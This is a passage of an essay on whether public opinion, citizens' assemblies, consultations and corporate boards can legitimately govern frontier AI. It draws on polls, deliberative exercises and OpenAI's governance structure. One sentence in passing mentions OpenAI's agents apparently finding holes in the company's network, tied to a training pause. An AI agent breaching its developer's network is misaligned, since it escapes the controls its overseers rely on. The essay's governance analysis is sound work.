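In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

Similarly, in an earlier American survey, from 2023, about 22% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. *Effective AI Outreach* argues that at least 22% should then have worried a lot. That doesn't quite follow, because people accept many grim facts, including their own deaths, without dwelling on them. The answers may well be sincere, but they are weak evidence that people would do anything about the danger.

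Opposition to data centres looks much stronger. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their area, and its senior editor, Jeffrey Jones, expected such intense opposition to lead to local activism and lawsuits. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

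An AI safety group cannot assume that these voters share its concerns. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and let them answer in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 65% were opposed. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% of respondents expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

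### How AI ranks against other issues

The most quoted figure from NBC's exit poll is that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, splits this into 23% who said crucial and 33% who said major. It describes the question as being about data centres, whereas Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as being about AI and data centres. The difference matters because a voter who is angry about data centres raising her electricity bill may have no opinion on how fast Anthropic should train its next model.

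Voters could also name more than one major factor. About nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). By comparison, 56% is a sizeable share but not a remarkable one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise says that data centres were not voters' most important issue. This may not be independent evidence, since NBC ran its exit poll jointly with other news organisations.

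In a stricter question, voters had to choose the country's most important problem from six options. The economy got 39% and the state of democracy 33%, according to *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), an article on the NBC poll in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. AI was not among the options, so the poll doesn't show how many would have chosen it. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin did include data centres, which ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

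Some AI safety advocates accept this. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and urges many of them to work on AI risk, wrote in late November that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want AI developed more carefully. But he says in 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that this "isn't yet extremely important to them".

A majority can fail to sway a legislator if few of its members vote on the issue. Suppose 100 voters split as they did in NBC's spring poll, where 57 were more worried about AI's risks and 34 were more impressed by its benefits. Suppose also that two people in the first group and four in the second will vote based on AI alone. A legislator who sides with the 57 gains two votes and loses four. Anyone who wants the majority to prevail therefore has to make people care more about the issue, which is what Wiblin asks his readers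 to do. An advocate who does this is trying to change the public's priorities as well as convey its views.

### How wording moves the answers

In April 2026, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters some of the questions NBC had asked weeks earlier, but offered different answer choices. The table's first two rows compare these polls, with NBC's results on the left. The third row compares Fox polls from November 2025 and April 2026. The last row compares YouGov's figure with one from a British survey in which people listed, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years.

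| Subject | One way of asking | Another way of asking |
|---|---|---|
| General view of AI | 26% positive, 46% negative, 28% neither | 43% favourable, 54% unfavourable |
| Better party on AI | Republicans 20%, Democrats 19%, neither good 33%, both the same 24% | Republicans 46%, Democrats 51% |
| Daily life | 50% call AI a good thing | 33% say it helps, 38% that it hurts, 28% no difference |
| Extinction | 53% call destruction by AI likely | About 9% name AI |

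The second row is the most instructive because 57% of voters declined to prefer either party when offered that option, while a poll without it would suggest that nearly everyone had a preference. The last row is harder to interpret because it compares two countries, and a person can think AI is likely to destroy humanity and still name three likelier causes. In the British survey, 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear and similar weapons.

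A pollster can also get opposite results from the same people by asking about different subjects. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that voters in the April poll said by 63% to 13% that AI hurt people's privacy, but by 38% to 32% that it helped American competitiveness. A campaign for strict rules could publish only the first result, and an industry group only the second, without inventing anything. The earlier poll, described in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, showed a milder contrast, with 50% calling AI good for day-to-day life but only 37% calling it good for society.

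Separate polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, so an experiment gives better evidence. The economist Brodeur tested messages about AI and the environment in a randomised online study. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. The effects were nearly the same whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages.

Many published figures come from organisations with a stake in the issue. A manufacturing group published Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), a poll of 1,800 registered voters. It found that 73% thought data centre projects should maximise job growth by using American-made materials. The wording of the question included the jobs but not the price of the materials.

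Message tests go further, since their purpose is to find out what persuades people. For *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report on how to win public support for AI, the consultancy Teneo surveyed 2,004 British adults and found that a promise of shorter waiting times in the health service worked better than grand visions of a changed society. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by contrast, Engagious tried to persuade Americans to worry about catastrophe by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both tests are useful to campaigners, but the opinions people give after a carefully chosen message are poor evidence of what they thought before it.

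### What people say they would give up

A late 2025 poll of 1,928 British adults did ask about trade-offs. Global Government Forum's *great public expectations* reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters would restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds even if those uses brought economic benefit. In a 2025 US Gallup poll cited in the technology founder's essay, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

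These are the most helpful results for AI safety groups, and they make it hard for industry-backed groups to claim that the public shares their impatience. But the phrase "slows things down" makes the delay sound minor. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a cancer drug arriving two years late, or a Chinese company taking the lead. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads out. The British answer, taken literally, would have kept most chatbots off the market, since nobody has proved them safe, and it is doubtful that 89% want that.

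Engagious found that people backed all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included a compulsory "kill switch" for a crisis and stronger controls on chip exports. Legislators could therefore pass some of what safety groups want without first settling who is right about extinction.

### Which harms move people to act

In March 2026, Cathy Rogers's organisation, Social Change Lab, ran a randomised, preregistered trial to learn which AI harms make people willing to act. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms and then answered questions about what they would do. The technology founder's essay gives the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all the harms tested. By the end, more than a quarter of participants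 had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index ranks the harms against one another, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people are ready to act on it. The petition result covers the whole trial, so it does not show which harm led people to sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but angry people may differ from calm ones in other ways, and making someone angrier might not make them act. A single session in Britain is also not enough to predict what a long campaign would do elsewhere.

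Social Change Lab had planned such tests to help AI safety campaigners. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk*, promised evidence that they and their funders could use immediately. Many of the intended readers would have preferred a high score for extinction, which makes the low score more believable. The proposal also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the organisation's recent donors, and a sceptic might point to this because environmental damage ranked first. However, randomisation leaves less room for that kind of bias than an ordinary poll does.

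Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction might fail to move people because they push away thoughts of death, find exponential change hard to grasp, and see nothing in the story that relates to their own lives. Attendance at protests partly fits the trial's low score for extinction. PauseAI's largest protest, held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. However, signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The protesters are also unrepresentative of the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest in San Francisco as a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

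The founder concludes that campaigners should start with harms close to home and work up to rules for frontier models, a step the essay calls the least proven part of its argument. The approach is honest if the group tells its recruits what it hopes they will eventually support. But if a group recruits people over water bills and then tells Congress that they support a ban on superintelligence, it has done what the super PACs did with advertisements that never mentioned AI.

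### Where each side matches the public

The table compares American and British poll results with the usual positions of AI safety groups and of industry-backed groups such as Leading the Future, though individual groups differ.

| Question | The public | AI safety groups | Industry-backed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Large majorities want them | Want them, often stricter | Want one lighter national framework |
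| Speed | Safety first, even if slower | Slower, and some want a halt | Faster |
| Who oversees safety | Government or independent regulators | Mostly the same | Would leave more to companies |
| Leading worries | Jobs, privacy, local effects of data centres | Loss of control, extinction | Conflicting state laws, falling behind abroad |
| Benefits | Many find AI useful, but doubt it is good for society | Say less about them | Put them first |

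AI safety groups are closer to the majority on rules and speed than on what to worry about most. Industry-backed groups are right that many people find AI useful, but few people support leaving companies to oversee themselves. Neither of the large campaign networks clearly represents the majority on data centres, the issue on which voters have acted most decisively. NDTV Profit calls both unabashed promoters of AI.

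Public opinion may also shift towards the views of whoever campaigns hardest. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety supported a campaign in which online video makers with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their audiences to sign a call for a global slowdown. The Center's president said the aim was to give people a stronger voice. The campaign may do that, but the Center would also be partly responsible for any later rise in support for a slowdown.

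Even without that complication, majority agreement gives an advocate no authority to decide. It does make the advocate's claim to speak for others more credible, especially if the opinion lasts after people hear both sides, which an ordinary poll seldom checks. But the 1,000 voters whom NBC interviewed in the spring did not choose PauseAI or Leading the Future to act for them, they cannot dismiss either one, and hardly any of them will have read a bill that either group supports.

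An advocate whom most people oppose may still be right. In 1961 Gallup asked Americans about the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge racial segregation, and 61% disapproved of what they were doing. Many disputes about AI also depend on facts that public opinion cannot change. For example, OpenAI's agents would be just as likely to find another hole in the company's network if every voter stopped worrying about them.

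## Asking the public directly

Pollsters usually record the first answer that comes to mind. Governments, researchers and companies have also tried to learn what people think when they can answer at length or study the subject first. They have invited written comments from anyone, brought together groups of people chosen at random, and asked members of the public how AI products should behave.

### Open consultations

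In an open consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a list of questions and accepts written answers from anyone until a deadline. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, the United States about models with publicly available weights, and Colombia about a draft national plan.

| Country | Submissions | Largest group | Time to reply | What the government did next |
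|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | Individuals (36% of those published) | Two months | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group |
| United States | 326 | Individuals (74%) | Five weeks | Published a report that did not explain how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia | 73 | Academics (58%) | Nine days | Published the final plan six days after the deadline |

None of the three governments advertised widely. American officials announced their consultation at Washington think tanks, then published 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Respondents left most of them unanswered. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained of trouble finding it. Australia did better, adding roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants.

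Aaronson and Moreno object that far less than 1% of each population replied. Australia received 510 submissions, about one for every 50,000 people. But who replied matters more than how many did. NBC could learn something about American voters from 1,000 interviews because it chose whom to interview. A million replies to a consultation could still come mostly from lobbyists and people who were already angry.

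Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments had changed policy in response to public comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which created its expert group after submissions called for specialised oversight, although the group lasted only until September 2024. Colombia's ministry told them that it had used relevant contributions, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. The American report advised against restricting open weights for the time being, as many commenters wanted, but did not indicate whether their comments had influenced that advice.

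US federal agencies generally must invite public comments before making a binding rule, and must consider them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, University of Washington researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Some critics fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, so the researchers counted the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

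These results count against only one form of capture. A company's most valuable evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which need no citation. Companies can also meet officials in private. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The researchers could not measure whether this evidence changed regulators' minds.

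The study is also a poor guide to ordinary people's comments. The researchers removed mass mailings and 10,452 comments under two pages long, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. Businesses were the largest group in the remaining 2,664 comments, with 709, so the filtering must have excluded more than nine in ten comments from individuals. This was reasonable for a study of citations, but short comments can still give the government information it asked for, such as an illustrator's one-paragraph account of losing work to AI.

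In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the 10,068 responses to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The model assigned 16 to large technology companies, 249 to smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 to "civil society". The last label is misleading, because the category included private individuals, trade associations, the bank JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The researchers kept most of the short comments but discarded 485 responses as unserious, off topic or vague. These included "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", although that comment arguably expresses a policy preference.

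Technology companies mostly asked for light federal rules that would override state laws. Universities and rights groups put more weight on accountability and protection from harm. In 463 responses, people attacked AI without offering detailed proposals. They often did so because they regarded training on creative work as theft, and some wanted AI development to stop.

The respondents selected themselves, so their responses cannot be a representative snapshot of American opinion, though Carvão and colleagues call them one. The study appeared in June 2025, before the plan, so it could not test who influenced the plan. Leading AI companies praised the final plan, but their comments may not have shaped it. Trump had already ordered a plan to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, so the White House was asking how to reach a goal it had chosen beforehand.

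*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the time when an agency referred to a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Earlier research found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had more influence than others on final rules. If the same is true of AI rules, businesses can get more of what they want than universities do, even when they supply less evidence.

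### Choosing participants by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror the population. They hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Supporters see it as a remedy for self-selection. Radio New Zealand's *The House* (2026) reports on a forum at New Zealand's parliament where the essayist Mika Hervel complained that committees keep hearing from the same people. Others might reply that those people include subject experts and those a law would affect most.

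Organisers usually work in five steps:

1. They send invitations to thousands of randomly selected people or addresses.
2. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and perhaps education.
3. The members read a briefing, question experts and hear from interested groups.
4. Facilitators lead discussions in small groups, so that confident speakers do not take over.
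5. The members vote on recommendations.

People can refuse the invitation, so some self-selection remains, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics.

In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 people chosen in this way wrote 20 proposals for governing AI, focused on privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. To begin the selection, the national statistical office gave the center, which is part of a technical university in Lausanne, 7,000 random addresses balanced by sex and by age from 16 upwards. The center hopes the proposals will guide policymakers, but it cannot require anyone to adopt them.

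In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator helped to commission two 18-member citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. The jurors considered whether they would accept a less accurate AI system in exchange for explanations of its decisions. They preferred accuracy for medical decisions, but for job applications and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. The regulator drew on their views in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, which organisations have no legal duty to follow.

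A deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures changes in opinion. Participants answer a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters took part in one called America in One Room, which covered immigration and other national issues. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

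A change that large suggests that some people would answer ordinary polls differently after a weekend of discussion. It does not prove that the later opinions were wiser, or that participants kept them after returning to friends and family. No legislature had promised to act on the results.

Some assemblies on other subjects have had more effect on law. Between late 2016 and spring 2017, 99 Irish citizens and a judge considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In the final votes, 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then took up the question, the government called a referendum for May 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly gave politicians a reason to act on an issue they had long avoided, though decades of campaigning and an earlier shift in public opinion also contributed to the result.

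France's citizens' convention on climate was less successful. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter" to parliament, the voters or the relevant officials. He rejected three almost immediately, and his government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had used their work.

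How well an assembly represents a country depends partly on its size. Max Rashbrooke, another speaker in New Zealand, thought that 100 representative people would probably reach similar conclusions to the whole country, if everyone could fit in one room. That is likely when opinion is lopsided, but less so when it is close. If 55% of the population would support a policy after full discussion, a random group of 100 would still have a majority against it about 13% of the time, and a group of 40 about 21% of the time. In an assembly of 40, a 35 to 5 vote is therefore good evidence of what the country would conclude, but a 21 to 19 vote is very weak evidence.

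### Attempts at a global assembly

Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Researchers call for a permanent one in Britain in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. National assemblies would still leave out most of the people a frontier model affects.

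Proposals to include the public go back several years. An article in Fortune (2023) imagined a global assembly that would agree on the limits of AI and a bill of rights, while local assemblies worked out policies for their own countries. Its precedent was the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which included four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens and worked in many languages. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that such a body could weaken the nationalism that drives competition over AI. According to Democracy Without Borders, a coalition that launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025 planned a global deliberative poll and local dialogues, with a target of 10,000 people from over 100 countries.

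The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) announced a white paper by researchers and charities who want a "citizens' track" in those talks. Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that without public participation, efforts to deploy and govern AI will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still designing its community assemblies in September.

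The closest working example is a Global Citizens' Assembly on food. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports that the assembly's 105 members began meeting in January to discuss how to feed everyone while dealing with climate change. Most countries will have no member in a group of that size. If seats follow population, each member represents about 77 million people, and a country as small as New Zealand would have a member in about one of every fifteen such assemblies.

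### What AI companies have asked

The best-known exercises run by AI companies concerned how their products should behave rather than whether to release them.

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023, it ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles from roughly 1,000 Americans, who could propose statements and vote on other people's. Anthropic merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the public's version to train a model that it released.

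The experiment did not become the normal way to write the constitution. A small internal team wrote the new version that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself. Over one week in 2025, the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. But the interviews left out people who did not use Claude, and participants answered individually, without hearing one another's arguments.

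OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which also began in 2023, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, compares the programme to market research and complains that it had no connection to release decisions. OpenAI later went somewhat further. In August 2025, it reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should respond, compared their views with its written rules and changed some of the rules.

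Participants talked to each other more in Meta's community forums. In 2022, Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 and again in 2024, Meta held a forum with more than 1,000 people from several countries about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how companies should store data. Meta used the results to inform its policies and products, but made the decisions itself.

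Companies may have commercial reasons for asking the public. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. They found that firms mostly involved outsiders to please customers or comply with rules, and seldom to share power. Most of those surveyed came from an online panel, so the findings may not hold at frontier developers. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that involving the public would ease anxiety about AI and increase its adoption. Rose, who works at IBM, may be right, but a company that consults people to increase adoption has little reason to ask whether they want the product at all.

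### How much power changed hands

Ovadya and colleagues designed the Democracy Levels, a scale that separates exercises like these from a real transfer of power. At level 0, where OpenAI's decisions of September 2026 sit, the company decides alone. At level 5, it gives up even the choice of when and how to consult. The researchers illustrate the levels in between with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At level 1, a representative group makes recommendations when the company chooses to ask, and the company decides what to do with them. At level 2, the group writes the rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the company cannot veto the rules, provided they are feasible and answer the question the group was asked. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a condition set in advance is met,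 so the company cannot avoid it by not asking.

The same scale also works for governments. Ovadya and colleagues place the Anthropic and Meta examples in the table, and the other placements are based on their definitions.

| Case | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responses on the US AI Action Plan | 0, or 1 at most | Respondents selected themselves, and the White House could ignore them |
| Swiss assembly and British juries | 1 | Officials could use or ignore the advice |
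| Anthropic's 2023 constitution project | Arguably 1 | Anthropic decided afterwards what to adopt |
| Meta's community forums | 1 | The results informed Meta's decisions |
| French climate convention | 1 | Macron's promise did not bind him |
| Irish abortion referendum | 3 | The assembly only advised, but the vote of the whole electorate was binding |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts | 4 | It regularly makes rulings that Meta must follow |

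The Oversight Board, in the last row, has more power than any of the lottery-based groups, although nobody designed it to represent the public. The levels measure how much power a company or government gives up, not whether the people receiving it are well chosen or well informed. The framework has a separate list of questions for that, on matters such as representation, resistance to manipulation and whether the public knows about the process. Two of the people who designed the framework work at Meta, but the company's forums received a low rating of 1.

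Anthropic could have reached level 2 just by announcing beforehand how it would merge, reword and reject statements. If it had promised to adopt the statements that survived, the same exercise with the same 1,000 people would have reached level 3.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving the public more power through government purchasing. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions from those proposed by companies, researchers and large public petitions. To win certain federal contracts, a developer would have to train its model on one of the three. This would be close to level 4 for the government's own purchases, because the council would meet without officials having to convene it. Developers could still ignore the council by giving up the contracts, and it would choose how models behave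 but not whether a dangerous one should exist.

### Advice that nobody has to take

The usual complaint about these exercises is that participants can talk but not decide. The Odyssean Institute, citing Himmelreich, warns that democratisation becomes a symbolic gesture unless participants have real authority. The French convention partly supports this complaint. Its members spent months on their proposals, and the president, who had praised the experiment, then chose among them.

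Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies and governments have to build up the ability to share power, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. A binding decision by a group that misunderstood the question would be worse than good advice. This problem appears in the statements Anthropic collected from the public, such as "AI should be more convenient", which gives an engineer almost no guidance. The Odyssean Institute blames the organisers, who it says explained too little, rather than the participants.

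This is a good reason to start with advice, but it could also be an excuse to stay at level 1 forever. As a compromise, companies could make a decision binding for a limited time. Ovadya and colleagues suggest two years, or until a model passes an agreed test. Even an advisory group gains some power if the sponsor must publish its reasons for rejecting each recommendation, because voters and journalists can then judge them.

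### Who writes the question and the briefing

As Lazar and Pascal warned, a sponsor also chooses what to ask. The Odyssean Institute objects that OpenAI's call for proposals assumed AI should have a part in democratic decisions, which citizens might have wanted to question first. A forum on how a chatbot should handle people's data likewise starts from the premise that the chatbot will exist. Anyone who wanted development to stop could not have said so by answering Meta's question.

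The remedy is to let someone other than the companies set the agenda. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens has chosen topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to debate what the assemblies recommend. Frazier's plan would let the public propose a constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures. That rule favours campaign groups with mailing lists, but it at least lets people outside the companies propose options.

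The briefing may matter more than the question, because most participants know little about frontier AI when they arrive. Frazier would give his council three months of training with material compiled by AI experts in government and industry. Companies regulated by the council's choices could then influence how its members understand those choices before they hear from any critics. A federal centre for AI standards would vet the material, but its staff also depend on the companies for much of what they know.

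Organisers of deliberative polls usually ask people on opposing sides to approve the briefing, and many assemblies let members call their own witnesses. The constitutional lawyer Andrew Butler told the forum in New Zealand that, according to studies, framing the issue and choosing the right people are important, and that facilitation was probably the hardest part, Radio New Zealand reports. The British juries in Coventry and Manchester reached similar conclusions, which suggests that their answers did not depend on a few dominant speakers. But they followed the same programme, so a slanted briefing could have influenced both. A sponsor could test for this by having rival teams of experts each brief a different assembly, then comparing the votes.

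### Whether there is time

Ireland's referendum came about nineteen months after the assembly's first meeting. OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 lasted eleven days. No assembly could have met, learned how the network filter worked and voted before the company resumed training.

Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow but think better designs could speed them up. Landemore proposes a three-stage plan. First, companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should and should never do, and would produce a draft global constitution within months. (OpenAI alone reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026.) Next, people would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace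 the draft. If time ran out, the world would still have the earlier version.

The first stage is fast because it skips the discussion that makes an assembly better than a poll. It would also depend on companies that have a stake in the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with surveys in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. A model that summarised millions of answers might therefore skew the summary towards the values in its own answers. She suggests having several models challenge one another's drafts, but the same few companies would still control all the models.

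The objection that public decisions take too long is weaker when the public is setting standing rules. An assembly could spend six months setting a limit on risk, and engineers could then apply it within hours. But the limit would not help with a danger nobody foresaw when the assembly met.

### A few people speaking for billions

The roughly 1,000 people who proposed principles for Claude were all Americans, but people in at least 159 countries use it. A global assembly would include other nationalities, but its members would still be claiming to represent people who hadn't chosen them. Selecting members by lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but it doesn't let those who miss out remove a member who represents them badly.

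The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). The members of an assembly change their minds because they have heard evidence that other people have not, so a discussion that works well may leave them further from the public they are meant to resemble. If their decision were binding, everyone else would have to defer to a view they do not hold, for reasons they have never heard.

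Landemore accepts that her consultation would leave many people out, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is not very reassuring for a choice that may be hard to reverse, because women in many countries waited more than a century for the vote. Her proposal to publish differences between regions is a better answer to that problem. If Europeans put privacy first while Indians and Africans put development first, a global average would describe almost nobody's priorities.

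Ireland addressed Lafont's objection by letting the whole electorate vote after the assembly had finished. Support was similar in the assembly (64%) and the referendum (66%), although the two groups voted on slightly different questions, and Irish voters had been arguing about abortion for most of their lives. Hardly anyone has spent that long thinking about when a developer should stop training a model, so the conclusions of an assembly on AI could differ much more from voters' views. There is also no worldwide referendum in which the other 8.1 billion people could overrule the assembly.

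## Which body could decide, and what each would need

A citizens' assembly disbands after it votes, so some permanent body has to apply its advice and decide any questions the assembly didn't discuss. There are five main candidates.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who can remove or overrule it | What it knows | How fast it acts | Whose interests it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board or trust | Shareholders, or its own members | The same people; sometimes a court | The most, if staff report to it | Hours or days | Nearly everyone outside the company |
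| National legislature | Voters | Voters and courts | Little at first hand | Months or years | Foreigners and future people |
| Regulator or court | Mostly elected politicians | Legislators and higher courts | What it can make companies disclose | Days for an order, years for a lawsuit | Foreigners and people without lawyers |
| Licensed private auditor | Its founders, with a government licence | The licensing commission | What it may inspect | Weeks | People who are not its clients |
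| International body | Governments | Governments, especially powerful ones | What states and companies share | Years | People whose governments ignore them |

Rost bases a test for the unelected bodies on theories of delegation. Giving power to such a body works only if the people who give it can watch what the body does, judge the results and take the power back.

### Company boards and trusts

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* notes that Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Good Morning America (2024) reports that Altman was chief executive again four days after his dismissal.

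The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024)). The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not make the dismissal last once staff and the main investor opposed it. A board that wants to halt a profitable model could face the same problem.

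When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider interests beyond its shareholders' but decide how to weigh them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is stricter about safety and security, where directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not investors' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

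The Foundation's power comes from special Class N shares, so it would keep control even if it sold its 26% stake, according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company.

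The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging, but found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any staff of their own to oversee the company.

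The committee's independence is also limited. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. Paul Christiano became the second such director in September 2026, and the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Foundation's other nine directors still sit on both boards. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all model evaluations there, so the committee gained a specialist whose help the government will partly lose.

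Nobody outside OpenAI elects the Foundation's directors, who alone decide whether to give up the Class N shares. They must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. He can use that time to go to court, but the memorandum gives him no veto. The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, though still contrary to its charitable mission.

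When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees were to have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose most of its directors. But a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, so investors could overrule the people meant to restrain them. The public could not overrule either group.

### National legislatures

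Legislators are the only candidates for this role whom voters can dismiss directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) opposes a central AI regulator but still argues that legislators should settle conflicts between particular groups and society as a whole, because such choices are political rather than technical.

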